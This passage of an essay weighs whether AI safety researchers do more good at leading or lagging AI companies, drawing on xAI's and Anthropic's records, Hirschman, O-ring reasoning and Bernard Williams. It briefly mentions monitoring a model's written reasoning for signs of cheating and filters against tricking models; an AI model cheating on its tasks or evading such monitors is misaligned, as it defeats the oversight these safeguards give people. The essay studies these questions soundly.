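One reply suggested that Shah was relying too much on his experience at Google, where systems are unusually complicated. He accepted that he might be doing this when he claimed that information flows badly through any fast-moving organisation with more than 1,000 people. But he was willing to bet that more Anthropic and OpenAI employees would agree with that claim than disagree.

Other replies described how managers could shut the group out by stopping its members from publishing evidence of danger, declining to hire worried people once they became a nuisance, or moving the most important work to a small trusted circle. Several participants agreed that the choice of people mattered. Ten researchers picked at random might achieve little, while a group with unusual energy and political skill could do more.

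Nobody in this discussion had data from such a company, but Shah's objection is persuasive because almost any restriction on a model delays or inconveniences the people building it. The computing budget matters less than whether someone senior will defend the group when a colleague complains. A researcher with an offer from a laggard should find out who that person would be.

### What happened to safety staff at the laggards

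xAI offers the closest real test, with an even smaller group than the one Shlegeris imagined. Devin Kim joined the company in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim's lawsuit says that he repeatedly complained about the company's neglect of safety and pressed for safety mechanisms. He alleges that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected them and then fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give company leaders a presentation on AI safety. xAI did not immediately comment, and the lawsuit gives only Kim's side.

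Kim says that xAI's founder, Elon Musk, wanted proper safety testing and that Ba ignored this. But a former employee quoted by The Decoder blamed Musk, who reportedly regarded safety measures as censorship, and said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Fortune says Ba led xAI's research and safety efforts. If Kim is right, the executive responsible for safety was blocking it, and a newcomer's only obvious ally above them would have been Musk.

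Other staff had trouble being heard too. Siddiqui and colleagues report that safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that their AI tools could let people make illegal sexual images. These teams struggled to find out which xAI team to contact, much as Shah would have predicted. In early December three senior people responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced they were leaving, and the flood of sexualised images came within weeks. Their departure may have removed a restraint, but the company had ignored warnings before they left.

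Norman Mu, who led the small team, wrote on leaving that it had completed xAI's first risk management framework, its first model cards (public descriptions of a model and how the company tested it) and several rounds of safety training for its models. Outside pressure probably helped with the framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised governments that they would publish one. Safety staff may find it easier to complete work that their employer has already promised to do.

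After the image scandal, while regulators in California, Britain and the European Union were investigating, xAI began recruiting more safety staff. This might have been a better time to join than the year before, because the company needed people and a candidate could have set conditions, such as a fixed share of computing power, a direct line to the chief executive or the right to publish test results. But some of the advertised work involved removing abuse and spam, which wouldn't do much to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

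The opportunity doesn't seem to have led to lasting change. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Musk reorganised xAI into four areas, all of them products, and told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration". Ba left the same week. If he had been the only obstacle, the safety team should have recovered, but in July the Future of Life Institute still found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

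Meta's record is more mixed. It published a safety framework in February 2025, as it had promised in Seoul, and its position in the institute's index has risen. But NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to have AI carry out up to 90% of its risk assessments of product changes. In October 2025, the company laid off some of the people who reviewed its products for privacy and other risks. Both moves mostly concerned everyday harms, so they are only indirect evidence of how Meta would treat someone working on catastrophic risk.

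Even less is publicly known about safety staff at Chinese developers. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed voluntary safety commitments organised by an industry association. The institute still gave all three an F for existential safety in 2026. Z.ai's small safety centre works on the immediate safety of its products, so a specialist in catastrophic risk could be one of the first there. But there is no well-documented case of an employee at one of these companies winning or losing an argument over a release. A foreign researcher might also struggle with the language and find it harder to build the relationships that Shlegeris's group would need.

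This record supports the second premise much better than the fourth. xAI's staff completed documents and some training, but they couldn't stop a harmful product launch, and at least one person who pushed for more says he lost his job because of it. xAI is only one laggard, but its record suggests that a researcher would need strong evidence that managers would support them before assuming they'd be even 13% as effective at a laggard as at a leader.

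### Officials who stayed during the Vietnam War

Hirschman considered a similar problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, written during the Vietnam War. Unlike a customer who stops buying bad bread, an official who resigns over a dangerous war still has to live with the consequences. The more dangerous the policy becomes, the more reason the official has to stay and try to prevent the worst.

He thought people usually reasoned this way to excuse their opportunism, but he reluctantly accepted that the argument had some force when a government could cause a disaster on the largest scale. The world might then need some sensible officials to tolerate policies they disliked, so that they would still have influence inside the government when a crisis came. A safety researcher could make a similar argument for working at a careless company that might build a catastrophically dangerous system.

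Hirschman also saw how a government could make dissent harmless. He drew on *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) by James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who had left the White House staff in 1966. Thomson described how the Johnson administration gave internal critics an accepted role. George Ball, the under secretary of state, became the official devil's advocate on Vietnam. His colleagues listened to his objections from time to time, felt they had considered the alternative, and went on expanding the war. They could easily discount what Ball said because they knew in advance what it would be.

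American troop numbers in Vietnam rose from about 23,000 at the end of 1964 to about 385,000 at the end of 1966. Ball resigned in September 1966. Nobody can know whether the war would have grown faster without him, but his objections didn't stop it. Hirschman thought that officials who never threatened to resign gave up much of their influence, and that governments were more likely to suffer from too many people staying than from too few.

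Staying did eventually give some critics influence. After the Tet Offensive, a large communist attack in early 1968, the American military asked for about 206,000 more troops. Civilian Pentagon officials who had come to doubt the war helped persuade the new defence secretary, Clark Clifford, to oppose the request, and Johnson sent only a small fraction of the troops. Their chance came when events had discredited the policy and a new superior was willing to listen. A researcher who joins a laggard may have to wait for a similar moment, and a dangerous AI system might cause harm before it comes.

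## The case for working at a leader

At a leader, the researcher with three job offers would join a large safety team whose members would do much of the same work anyway. The leader could still be the better choice if safety work is more productive at a company that already does a lot of it, managers act on what safety staff tell them, and rivals copy the leader's good practice. The leader also has to stay near the frontier, because rivals have little reason to copy a company whose models have fallen behind. Anthropic is the obvious test case because it has the best safety grade of the frontier companies and its founders hoped that others would follow its example.

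### Chains and layers

The case for working at a laggard assumes that each new member of a safety team adds less than the one before. Whether that is true depends on how safety measures combine. One reply to *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* named two possibilities, an "O-ring" process and a "Swiss-cheese" process.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, and the crew would have died even if the rest of the shuttle had been perfect. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer used the name for any work in which one bad step can ruin the whole product. If there are n steps and each succeeds with probability q, the whole process succeeds with probability qⁿ.

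Testing can stop the release of a dangerous model if somebody designs a test that would reveal the danger, runs it properly and reports the result honestly. The report also has to reach an executive who is willing to act on it.

Suppose the process at the leader has ten steps, each 90% reliable. The chance that they all go right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A researcher who makes one step perfect raises it to 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. At a laggard where each step is only 30% reliable, the chance of success is about 6 in a million, and perfecting one step raises it to about 20 in a million. The researcher adds about 2,800 times as much to the chance of success at the leader, although the step at the laggard had far more room for improvement.

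The table shows how the gain from perfecting one step depends on the number of steps.

| Steps in the chain | Gain at the leader (steps 90% reliable) | Gain at the laggard (steps 30% reliable) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 70 points |
| 2 | 9 points | 21 points |
| 3 | 8.1 points | 6.3 points |
| 5 | 6.6 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 3.9 points | 0.001 points |

The researcher should choose the laggard if the work has one or two steps, and the leader if it has three or more. Kremer showed that in this kind of work the most reliable people tend to work together, because each is worth more alongside colleagues who rarely make mistakes. If AI safety is like this, researchers who cluster at Anthropic may be in the right place.

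The psychologist James Reason's Swiss-cheese model compares defences against accidents to slices of cheese. Every slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only when the holes line up. Suppose each layer of defence stops half of the hazards that reach it. A laggard with two layers lets 25% through, and a third layer cuts this to 12.5%. A leader with six layers lets 1.6% through, and a seventh cuts this to 0.8%. The extra layer stops 16 times as many hazards at the laggard, so diminishing returns apply again.

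Most companies probably have some safeguards that work as layers and some that work as a chain. Security, limits on who can use a model and monitoring of what it does are layers, since each helps even if another is missing. Getting a warning acted on is a chain, since every step has to work. At X, safety teams warned managers about the image tools and nothing came of it, which suggests that at a laggard the last step can fail however good the earlier ones are.

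The O-ring calculation also treats each company separately. If a catastrophe at either company would harm everyone, all 20 steps at the two companies have to go right. Perfecting one step then multiplies the chance of success by 1.1 at the leader and by 3.3 at the laggard. The laggard is again the better place to work, but the overall chance of success stays below 1 in 100,000, so neither job does much good. The O-ring argument therefore favours the leader mainly when the leader is likely to build the most dangerous systems first, or when a failure at the laggard would do limited damage.

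### Whether managers listen

Another person who replied to Xu had spent tens of hours trying to understand and influence the cultures of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They thought Anthropic's safety culture was not yet good enough but was close, because its leaders and enough of its staff already took the danger seriously. Google DeepMind seemed too large and bureaucratic to fix, with too small a share of its staff taking the danger seriously. On this view, a modest effort could make Anthropic the one good frontier company but would change very little at Google DeepMind.

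The reply dates from 2024, and Anthropic has since lost much of the advantage of being small. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company now has more than 5,000 employees and, according to former staff and others familiar with it, has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that an organisation of more than about 1,000 people can't act like a single decision-maker.

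Nanda is more optimistic about large companies than the person who replied to Xu. He had expected that somebody at Google DeepMind would already be doing anything worth doing, but found otherwise. He says companies are "not efficient markets internally", so a safety team can find useful things to do that nobody objects to but nobody else would get round to. His manager, Rohin Shah, is less optimistic about the practical side. Shah told Wiblin in December 2025 that carrying out safety work within a frontier company's competing constraints was harder than knowing what work to do.

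In Nanda's account, a few senior people at Google DeepMind deal with the rest of the company, and most of the safety staff support them by doing good research. Executives accept a safety measure much more easily if someone has already written the code, measured its cost and checked for side effects. He also told 80,000 Hours that safety staff should say when a fear is exaggerated, because managers will then take them more seriously when something is wrong. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, has been more sceptical. She has seen technical people join AI companies hoping to influence executives, but then spend most of their time on research and lack the political skills they needed. Nanda thought this was partly true. An ordinary researcher at a leading company will probably influence managers through a well-placed boss, if at all.

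The evidence from Anthropic is mixed. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) credits the company with several decisions that required sacrifice. It brought in outside evaluators, delayed its next large training run and moved a substantial number of researchers from improving models to making them safe. But Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team there and left in about August 2026, was disturbed by how much it took for the company to make any decision that risked putting it behind competitors. Managers there seem to listen to safety concerns, but are much more reluctant to act on them when doing so could weaken the company's competitive position.

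### An exit that created a competitor

Seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had also clashed personally.

Most people who leave a company in protest withdraw their labour and perhaps criticise the company afterwards. Anthropic's founders also built a competitor, which gave them a way to influence OpenAI from outside. If customers and recruits preferred a careful company, OpenAI would have to become more careful to keep up. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". But OpenAI also lost some of its most safety-minded leaders, who could no longer argue for caution from inside, much as Hirschman's railway lost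 its best critics.

*It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, an April Fools' post from 2025, mocks a familiar story by pretending that nobody has ever thought of leaving an AI company to start a safer one. It proposes that the new company should have a non-profit board with the power to dismiss its chief executive. OpenAI had such a board, and its staff defeated the board when it used that power. The joke has a serious point, because a new company soon needs money, computing power and customers, and these expose it to the pressures its founders wanted to escape.

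### Who copied the safety policy

The best evidence that good practice spreads from a leader is the frontier safety framework, a document in which a company sets out how it will test its strongest models and what it will do if they become dangerous. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Anthropic developed the first one with METR and published it in September 2023. These frameworks typically contain what Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, called "if-then commitments", which require the company to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability.

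OpenAI published its own frontier safety framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. By late 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced one, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that more than half of these came in 2025.

The order of publication is weak evidence of who copied whom. METR proposed the general idea to the whole industry the same month Anthropic adopted it. The British government was asking developers for their safety policies that autumn, before its summit at Bletchley Park. Most of the later frameworks followed promises companies made in Seoul. Anthropic may have anticipated decisions its rivals would have made anyway, much as a skilled investor picks a company that is already about to change.

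Even so, Anthropic probably influenced the early adopters. It showed that a company could publish such a policy and still compete, which made it harder for others to call the idea impractical. It also gave governments something to ask for. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes these frameworks as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the European Union's AI Act. It is harder for a company to drop a voluntary practice once legislators have written it into law.

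It is less certain whether the frameworks make anyone safer. Nanda thinks they help by creating "managed crises". When tests showed that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early warning level for hacking ability, people at the company became keen to develop protections before a model reached the dangerous level. A framework can give safety staff attention they would otherwise get only after an accident. However, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain. Outside checks on compliance are limited, and the frameworks usually lack the numerical limits on risk found in aviation or nuclear power. The report also cites a study which found that companies had kept their earlier voluntary promises unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft, which matters much more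 for catastrophic risk.

### The pause that Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic (2026) replaced this policy on 24 February with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. The company said it had learned a lot about the original policy's benefits and shortcomings. According to Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation for the change.

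The new policy is weaker in some ways and stronger in others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has sections on regular risk reports, their publication and their review by outsiders. Outsiders can use these to judge what the company is doing, which they couldn't easily do with a promise about the future. But the pause would have hurt Anthropic more than any other part of the policy, and the company dropped it as the race intensified.

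Weaker practice can spread from a leader too. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. A rival that wants to relax its rules can now point out that the most careful company has relaxed its own. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each company's caution now depends partly on what the others do, so an employee who persuades a leader to keep a burdensome promise may protect similar promises elsewhere, but the same dependence makes the leader harder to persuade.

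### Whether Anthropic sped up the race

A leading company that builds frontier models to gain influence also adds to the competition it worries about. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to try to improve AI capabilities at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable.

Zarkesh now thinks Anthropic has accelerated the race considerably. It pushed the frontier forward, increased the pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helped Chinese developers, who trained their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Zarkesh also criticizes Anthropic for hampering cooperation by taking such a dark view of its competitors and of China. The company justifies staying ahead by saying that others can't be trusted to lead, so its staff have a reason to keep believing it.

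Karnofsky argued the opposite when he spoke to Wiblin in July 2025. He thought some developers don't believe in the danger and others may not care, so he rejected the idea that every company would like to slow down but feels forced to race. He expected these developers to welcome Anthropic's withdrawal and recruit more easily after it. Even if everyone who shared his concerns stayed away from AI companies, he expected progress to slow only slightly. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has a large financial stake in the company.

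The early history partly supports him. Anthropic had trained a version of its Claude model by the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI set one off that November by releasing ChatGPT. This is fairly good evidence that the race would have started without Anthropic, but it doesn't show how fast the race would be going now. By 2026 Anthropic was among the companies setting the pace, and it is hard to believe that its competitors would have worked as urgently without it.

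Karnofsky's claim about the other companies has also become less accurate. By September 2026, the heads of several of them were calling for slower development. OpenAI has since published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and which companies usually keep private. Zarkesh sees this as a real step towards a shared way of pacing progress, but accepts that OpenAI may expect to benefit from such a scheme. If rivals are now willing to slow down together, Anthropic could do more harm by staying ahead out of distrust than it did when they were unwilling.

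### Where staff have moved

More employees have joined Anthropic from its rivals than have left it for them. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. The ratio for Google DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire also found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

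Google DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its recruits as Anthropic did, so the 11 to 1 ratio can't be due to unhappiness there. Anthropic was growing very quickly and hiring from everyone, which would produce a lopsided ratio even if staff were equally content at both companies. The figures cover engineers and employees in general, so they don't show where safety researchers went. They also predate Meta's hiring spree and Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, which will help many of Anthropic's staff afford to leave.

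Some well-known safety staff have moved between leading AI companies. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI in May 2024, and took up similar work. In February 2026, OpenAI recruited Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead its preparations for severe risks. A move like this may spread good practice more effectively than a published policy, because the person brings experience of making the policy work.

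The main lesson from these figures for the researcher is that a company attracting so many people and losing so few can probably find a strong second choice for most posts.

### Why people join Anthropic anyway

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character and the principles it should follow. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a frontier company can study the strongest models and set an example for the industry in ways that outsiders can't. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits that this thought experiment could mislead, because Anthropic's staff would be doing something else and safety researchers might be spread more widely.

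Carlsmith's choice doesn't depend on that judgement, however. He thinks a person can do good at an organisation that does harm overall, provided their own work pushes in a better direction. He doesn't treat his employer as safe, either. He puts the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future at more than 10%, and believes no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

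Carlsmith also takes seriously the objection that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety. If they all share one employer, they may come to think alike, hesitate to criticise it and leave other institutions short of talent. He joined anyway because his particular role suited him better at Anthropic than anywhere else. That is a good reason for a philosopher with a rare opportunity, but a weaker one for a researcher whose skills would be equally useful at Google DeepMind or an independent institute.

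Others have concluded that safety-minded staff shouldn't work at a leading company. Jacob Coxon resigned because he thought the company was gambling with people's lives. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". His acquaintances aren't a representative sample, but their view is coherent, because the company that gets furthest ahead may be the first to build something it can't control.

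Adler's remark can also support working at Anthropic. If the company is the most likely source of a catastrophe, its safety team's work matters more than any other's. Someone who trains larger models there has little defence against the criticism, but a researcher whose tests could delay a dangerous training run has a much better one, as long as managers would act on the results.

### Research that other companies can use

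Shlegeris doubts that one more person at Anthropic would do much to help put safety measures into practice, but he allows that it may still be a good place to do research that other companies can use. Karnofsky similarly thinks a frontier company can reduce risk by developing protections cheap enough for rivals to adopt, competing for recruits by being responsible, and telling the world what its models can do. One of his examples of a cheap protection is Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help.

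Karnofsky compares this to campaigns for cage-free eggs, which he supported at Open Philanthropy. A handful of protesters could often get a food company to promise better conditions for hens because the change was cheap, and companies have kept perhaps half or more of those promises. Cheap measures can also make AI safer, but he doesn't think the risk can become really low without government rules.

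Suppose a researcher at the leader develops a method that prevents 2 units of harm at every company that uses it. The leader adopts it, and five other companies might. If each has a 30% chance of doing so, the method prevents an average of 2 + 5 × 0.3 × 2 = 5 units, compared with 4 units from hands-on work at a laggard. The two jobs would be equally good if the chance of adoption were 20%. But if there is a 50% chance that a colleague at the leader would soon have developed the same method, the researcher's expected contribution is half as large, and the chance of adoption has to reach 60% for the job at the leader to be as good.

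The chance of adoption depends partly on who works at the other companies. Nanda says his team is much better placed than any outsider to get a new method into Google's models, because it knows which tests the product teams care about and how often a monitor can raise a false alarm before they object. Outsiders can help most by producing evidence strong enough to persuade such a team to pursue a method. A company like xAI, with almost no safety staff, has hardly anyone who could get a new method into its models. A leader's research will therefore tend to reach companies that are already fairly careful, and a few people at a laggard could make that research more valuable by putting it to use.

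Independent institutes can also produce such research. Nanda praises METR and Redwood Research for talking to company staff throughout their projects, which helps them work on things that companies will adopt. The leader's advantage over an institute is greatest for research that needs the newest models, a lot of computing power or knowledge that the company won't share. A researcher whose project needs none of these has less reason to help a frontier company by working there.

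Wiblin asked Nanda whether safety-minded researchers should choose the safest company or the most reckless one, and Nanda answered "somewhere in the middle". He wants every frontier company to have an excellent safety team, but thinks only certain people would achieve much at a company with little interest in safety. These people need to be good at navigating organisations, able to create their own opportunities and comfortable with colleagues who disagree with them about important things. They could start with work that also improves the product, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating.

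These people also need to think independently. Nanda finds it hard to hold a view very different from those around him, and advises anyone who finds this at least as hard not to join such a company. The problem exists at a leader too. Zarkesh's colleagues at Anthropic were intelligent and well-intentioned but shared many of the same biases, and Zarkesh recognised the full extent of these biases only after leaving.

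## Complicity and the pressures of staying

A researcher may conclude that joining an AI company would reduce the risk of catastrophe and still feel that taking the job would be wrong. Critics say that safety staff take part in wrongdoing, that they gradually lose their judgement, or that they lend their employer a reputation for care it hasn't earned. These charges need separate answers because an employee can fit one without fitting the others.

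### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar dilemma in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a PhD in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on even if George refuses, and that the job would go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would probably push the research along faster. He is making the offer partly because the other candidate is so zealous.

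A utilitarian, who judges actions by their total effect on well-being, would tell George to accept. His family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly.

Williams thought this answer was wrong, and he also objected to how obvious utilitarians find it. They leave out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what others do. If George refuses, the rival's work follows from his refusal, but George hasn't done that work or made the rival do it. Opposing these weapons may also be a commitment around which George has built his life. Williams thought it absurd to expect him to drop it just because other people's plans mean that doing so would have the best consequences. He called this demand an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between his convictions and his actions.

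Williams accepted that other considerations can outweigh integrity. In his companion example, a captain is about to shoot 20 prisoners, but offers to free the other 19 if a visitor named Jim kills one. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should do it. A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% may see their position as closer to Jim's than to George's. But unlike Jim, the researcher doesn't know exactly what their choice will achieve.

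One reply to Williams is that George is squeamish and puts his own moral purity above other people's safety. Williams answered that this reply treats George's reluctance as just an unpleasant feeling, when George experiences it as a judgement that the job is wrong.

MacAskill (2014) offers a better reply in defending people who take morally controversial jobs in order to donate their pay. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm, but did so to pay for Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have, because Engels had worked out what his deepest commitment required. The same point applies to anyone who takes an unpleasant job for a cause.

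Safety researchers are in an easier position than George because their daily work is meant to prevent the harm they fear. Williams's objection applies fully only if their job turns out to be mainly helping the company build more powerful models.

George's case changes if the job also lets him slow his colleagues' work. Suppose he would advance the weapons programme by 6 units a year and the rival would advance it by 10, so that accepting prevents 4 units of progress. If George could also hold up his colleagues' work by 3 units, accepting would prevent 7, and he would be acting on his opposition to the weapons every day. MacAskill gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them less efficient, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler had to hide what he was doing, but a safety tester usually doesn't, because the company has hired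 the tester to find reasons for delay.

If the job required George to defend the laboratory in public, he would have to say things he doesn't believe. Because he is known for opposing these weapons, he might reassure people whom the zealous rival couldn't, so he would be hardest to replace in the part of the job that does the most harm.

Finally, suppose George's name attracts two chemists who would otherwise have done something harmless, and each advances the programme by 3 units. He prevents 4 units of progress and causes 6, so a utilitarian should now tell him to refuse. Williams dismissed the idea that George's example would influence anyone, because George wasn't a public figure, but some AI safety researchers are public figures.

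### Taking part in wrongdoing

Someone can take part in a wrongful plan that would have gone ahead without them, so being replaceable isn't a complete defence. The Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics centre, explains this kind of complicity with the example of meat. If the meat industry causes massive, needless suffering for profit, people who buy its products are cooperating with its plan. But the argument works only if the buyer has reasonable alternatives.

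George has almost no alternatives, but the researcher with three job offers has a good one, the independent institute, and so has less of an excuse. The researcher could still answer that the institute isn't a real alternative because the work requires access to the newest models.

The company's plan must also be wrongful, and the employee must help carry it out. Many safety staff would accept that the plan is wrongful, or close to it. Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic while believing that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. Whether an employee is helping depends on the job. Someone who trains larger models clearly is, while the people whose tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra were obstructing a release. But those tests may also have helped OpenAI release the successor with more confidence, so even testers may be contributing to the plan.

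MacAskill answers the charge of complicity by considering who is harmed. An engineer at an oil company contributes to carbon emissions, which harm everyone slightly. If the engineer causes no more emissions than a replacement would have, nobody is worse off. An AI catastrophe would also threaten almost everyone, so if a safety researcher lowers the overall risk, the people exposed to it have reason to want that researcher at the company.

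This defence is only as good as the estimate behind it, which usually depends on guesses about what a replacement would do. MacAskill also accepts that causing extra harm counts for more than providing an equal benefit, so a small net gain may not justify a harmful job. *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* (Todd and MacAskill, 2017) makes the stronger claim that taking a job that directly causes significant harm is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even if the benefits seem greater. A modest estimated gain can reasonably justify research that is itself protective, but it is a poor reason to take a job that mainly speeds the company up.

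### Losing one's judgement

Capture is the gradual shift of an employee's judgement towards the employer's interests, and it can happen without anyone giving an improper order. Managers prefer safety research that helps them release the next model. Those projects get more computing power and praise, so ambitious researchers choose more of them. There is less support for work that might show the company should stop. Researchers can still sincerely call all of it safety work. Critics of the companies conclude that anyone hoping to change one from inside must gain influence, avoid capture, push against the company's financial interests, and survive the backlash long enough to have an effect.

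Social life adds to the pressure. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (Ellen, 2024) argues that long hours among people on similar pay make it hard to keep perspective. Being allowed to object can have the same effect. Hirschman's example of a dissenter made harmless was George Ball, the accepted critic of the Vietnam War. James Thomson assumed that Ball felt good after voicing his objections. An employee who has written a strong memo may likewise feel that they have done enough.

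About 5,300 Anthropic employees reportedly held shares worth a combined $232 billion when the company listed in November 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That is an average of about $44 million each, but a typical employee probably has much less, because at least 400 early hires would have $100 million or more, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). If delaying a model cut the share price by a tenth, someone with the average holding would lose about $4.4 million.

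Anthropic seems aware of the problem. Before the listing, it was asking job candidates what they would do if its shares fell to zero, and its chief executive had reportedly worried that AI workers were putting money before mission (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). The question may put off some candidates, but anyone who wants the job can guess which answer the company wants.

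No study has measured whether AI company shares change their owners' opinions about AI risk. Experiments in other settings suggest that a personal stake can change how people read evidence. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the documents from a real lawsuit over a road accident. One person in each pair represented the injured motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both guessed how much the judge had awarded, and earned a bonus for accuracy. When participants knew their side before reading the documents, the motorcyclist's side guessed about $18,600 more than the driver's. When they learned it only afterwards, the gap was about $6,900. Because participants were paid for accuracy, the results suggest that they sincerely believed their biased guesses.

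Owning shares can also change people's politics. In *Valuing Peace* (2019), Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen Israeli voters small amounts of Israeli or Palestinian shares to trade before the 2015 election. These voters became more likely to support parties that favoured the peace process. They also became more aware of the economic risks of conflict, so some may have changed their minds because of what they learned. Similarly, staff at an AI company learn things that outsiders don't know, so a change of opinion after joining isn't proof of capture.

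Jacob Coxon's account of Anthropic fits this kind of bias. He told Axios that he sometimes saw "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. The belief that every rival is dangerous is convenient for someone whose employer is racing those rivals, but it could also be true.

Samuel Marks's observation that more senior staff at AI companies are generally more concerned counts against a simple version of capture, in which money and company culture make people complacent. Senior people have usually spent the longest in the industry and own the most shares, so on that account they should be the least worried. But Marks was giving an impression, not survey results. Senior staff might also be more worried because they know more, or because the companies' earliest recruits were unusually worried to begin with.

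Capture could also leave people as afraid of AI as before but change what they think should be done about it. Marks wrote that developers continue despite the danger because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing less responsible rivals. A captured employee might believe there is a 10% chance of human extinction and still find a reason for their own company to keep going. An anonymous survey could test this by asking staff how dangerous AI is and what their employer should do about it, then comparing the answers of people with large and small shareholdings, but no AI company has published one.

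Wealth might also make employees more independent. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether staff would now leave. Someone who has sold $10 million of shares can risk offending a manager because they no longer need the salary. The pressure to stay and keep quiet is probably greatest just before employees can sell, when they have the most to lose.

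### Lending the company a reputation

Ellen argues that looking serious about safety helps AI companies recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers. A safety team could then raise a company's perceived safety more than its actual safety. If outsiders are reassured, they may allow the company to build systems they would otherwise have stopped, so on this view even good safety researchers can do harm by joining.

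The companies do use safety in this way. Just before Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit has been built into Anthropic's DNA". The company raised $81.3 billion from the listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Nobody knows how much of that it would have raised with a weaker reputation for safety.

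To show that safety staff do harm overall, Ellen would need to compare two effects that nobody has measured. Suppose a safety team makes each unit of a company's progress 10% less dangerous. If the team's good reputation allows the company to make 11% more progress, the total danger is roughly unchanged. If it allows only 2% more, the total danger falls by about 8%.

The argument also implies that the world might be safer if AI companies spent less on safety, a surprising conclusion to accept without measurements. Safety staff can also damage a company's reputation. Marks and Evan Hubinger reached millions of people by confirming that Anthropic's staff feared human extinction, and a team that monitors dangerous abilities can give regulators a reason to intervene.

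Even if a safety team improves a company's image, one more member may barely affect it. Investors and legislators are unlikely to notice whether a company has 200 safety staff or 201, but more likely to notice when a company with no safety team hires its first well-known researcher. The charge of complicity therefore applies most strongly to famous people and to the first recruits at a company that lags on safety. These are also the people who otherwise have the strongest case for joining such a company. Before letting the company announce their names, they could ask for the right to criticise it publicly.

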